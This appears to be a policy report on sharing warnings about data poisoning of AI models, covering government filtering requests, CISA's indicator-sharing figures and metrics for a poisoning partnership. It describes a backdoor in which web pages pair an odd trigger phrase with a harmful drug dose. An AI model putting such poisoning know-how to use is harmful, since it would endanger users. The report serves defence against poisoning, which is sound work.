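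When developers find poisoned images on an artist's website, they usually stop training on any images from the site, which is what the artist wanted. A sharing group can therefore mark the site as "do not train" without accusing its owner of an attack. It would be much less fair for members to exchange tools that remove the poison so that they can train on the images anyway. The group should reserve the word "malicious" for cases like the drug-dose backdoor, where someone has tried to make a model harm its users.

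### What a government may ask a company to filter

In the United States, officials may share facts with a company and try to persuade it to drop a source, but the First Amendment bars them from threatening to punish the company in order to suppress speech. The Supreme Court unanimously confirmed this in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a case about a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to stop working with a gun-rights group. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court rejected a challenge to the government's contacts with social media companies because the plaintiffs lacked the right to bring the case. That decision left largely unsettled when persuasion becomes unlawful pressure.

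CISA could therefore tell developers that 248 web pages pair an odd phrase with the same drug dose and let them decide what to do, but it couldn't threaten their federal contracts to make them stop training on a newspaper that criticises the president. A request to drop the Pravda network falls between these. It is probably lawful if it comes from CISA with evidence of coordinated copying. The same request might feel like an order if it comes from the head of an agency investigating the company.

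A government has more freedom when it is the customer. A federal agency can refuse to buy a medical product trained on data known to be poisoned. European governments can also go further against foreign propaganda. In 2022 the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from broadcasting there. It used published sanctions that the outlets could challenge in court, which is a better model than a private phone call to a developer.

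Agencies in any country could make their requests easier to trust by putting them in writing, attaching the evidence and publishing how many they make each year. They should also send the requests through a technical agency that has no power to punish the recipient.

### How CISA's automated sharing has performed

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which CISA set up in 2016, is the best-documented attempt at sharing between American companies and the government. Members connect their computers to a CISA server to send and receive indicators of cyber threats. AIS deals mostly with ordinary hacking, but a poisoning partnership could easily run into the same problems. The DHS inspector general published figures on the program in 2025.

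| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | Not given |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10,281,582 |

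Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. An earlier audit partly blamed CISA for having no plan to recruit and keep organisations that supply data, as The Record reported. A year later, CISA still hadn't finished that work.

The number of indicators rebounded in 2024, almost entirely because a cybersecurity platform joined that March. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. Without it, the total would have been about 1.5 million. The collapse in 2022 happened mainly because a federal participant that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing. The totals add several collections together, so they apparently count an indicator twice if it appears in two of them.

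The Congressional Research Service wrote in May 2026 that AIS mainly distributes indicators from government agencies. That doesn't fit the 2024 figures, and the mix of sources could change again if one large member leaves.

Quality became a problem before participation did. DHS Office of Inspector General (2020) and DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) both reported limited progress on quality while membership was still growing. More recently, the Commerce Department told its inspector general that many AIS indicators had too little context to show whether they were still relevant. A Treasury security team received information from CISA weeks or months after the attackers had been active, and it used a commercial service instead of connecting to AIS. CISA officials said participants were less concerned about the number of indicators than about the difficulty of finding those relevant to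 their industry. CISA now scores each indicator to help them choose.

The inspectors general concluded that sharing had improved overall in 2023 and 2024, and that agencies mostly shared information in good time. The participants that auditors interviewed found AIS useful. But the auditors approached 135 participants and only 10 gave any feedback, and satisfied members were probably more likely to reply.

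AIS costs about $1 million a month to run. At that rate, each indicator cost roughly $11 in 2023 and a little over $1 in 2024. Nearly all of that drop came from one new member, and nobody has shown that the other members became any safer.

Much less public evidence is available about the JCDC, which the company sent its report to. The 2025 audit mentions the JCDC only as one of the ways CISA distributes indicators, and gives no figures for how quickly the JCDC answers companies or how often they act on its warnings. Experts who advised GAO, Congress's auditor, for its report *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) still named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge, ten years after AIS began.

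### How to judge a poisoning partnership

The number of indicators shared is a poor measure of any sharing programme, especially one for poisoning. One warning about a popular dataset could be worth more than a million about web pages that nobody has trained a model on. Four other measures would be more useful.

**Time to warning** is the number of days from the first reproducible sign of an attack until a warning reaches the people affected. In the invented incident, the company reproduced the bizarre answer on day 2 and the host emailed downloaders on day 8, so the time to warning was six days. A partnership should publish the slowest cases as well as the typical one, since an average could hide a warning that took months.

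**The share of members contributing** would show whether a group depends on one or two of them, as AIS does. Poison is rare, so a fair count would also include members that search their data for a reported domain and tell the group they found nothing. Counting these replies would make free-riding easier to spot, because it would show which members never answer.

**The share of warnings acted on** depends on whether the warnings reach people. In the incident, all three developers who found the backdoor after the host's warning withdrew their models or began repairing them, but the host had heard back about only 60 of the 400 downloads, or 15%. The host should report both numbers, and could improve the response rate by asking users to leave an email address for security notices.

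Partnerships should tolerate far fewer false alarms in public warnings than in private questions to a dataset host, because a mistaken public warning does far more harm. If a partnership punished every false alarm, its members would wait until they were certain, and warnings would come later.

None of these measures includes the attacks that everyone missed. A partnership could estimate those by running drills. With the host's permission, an organiser would put harmless marked records into a test dataset, give copies to several members and tell only one what to look for. The organiser could then measure how long the warning takes to reach the rest and how many of them find the records.
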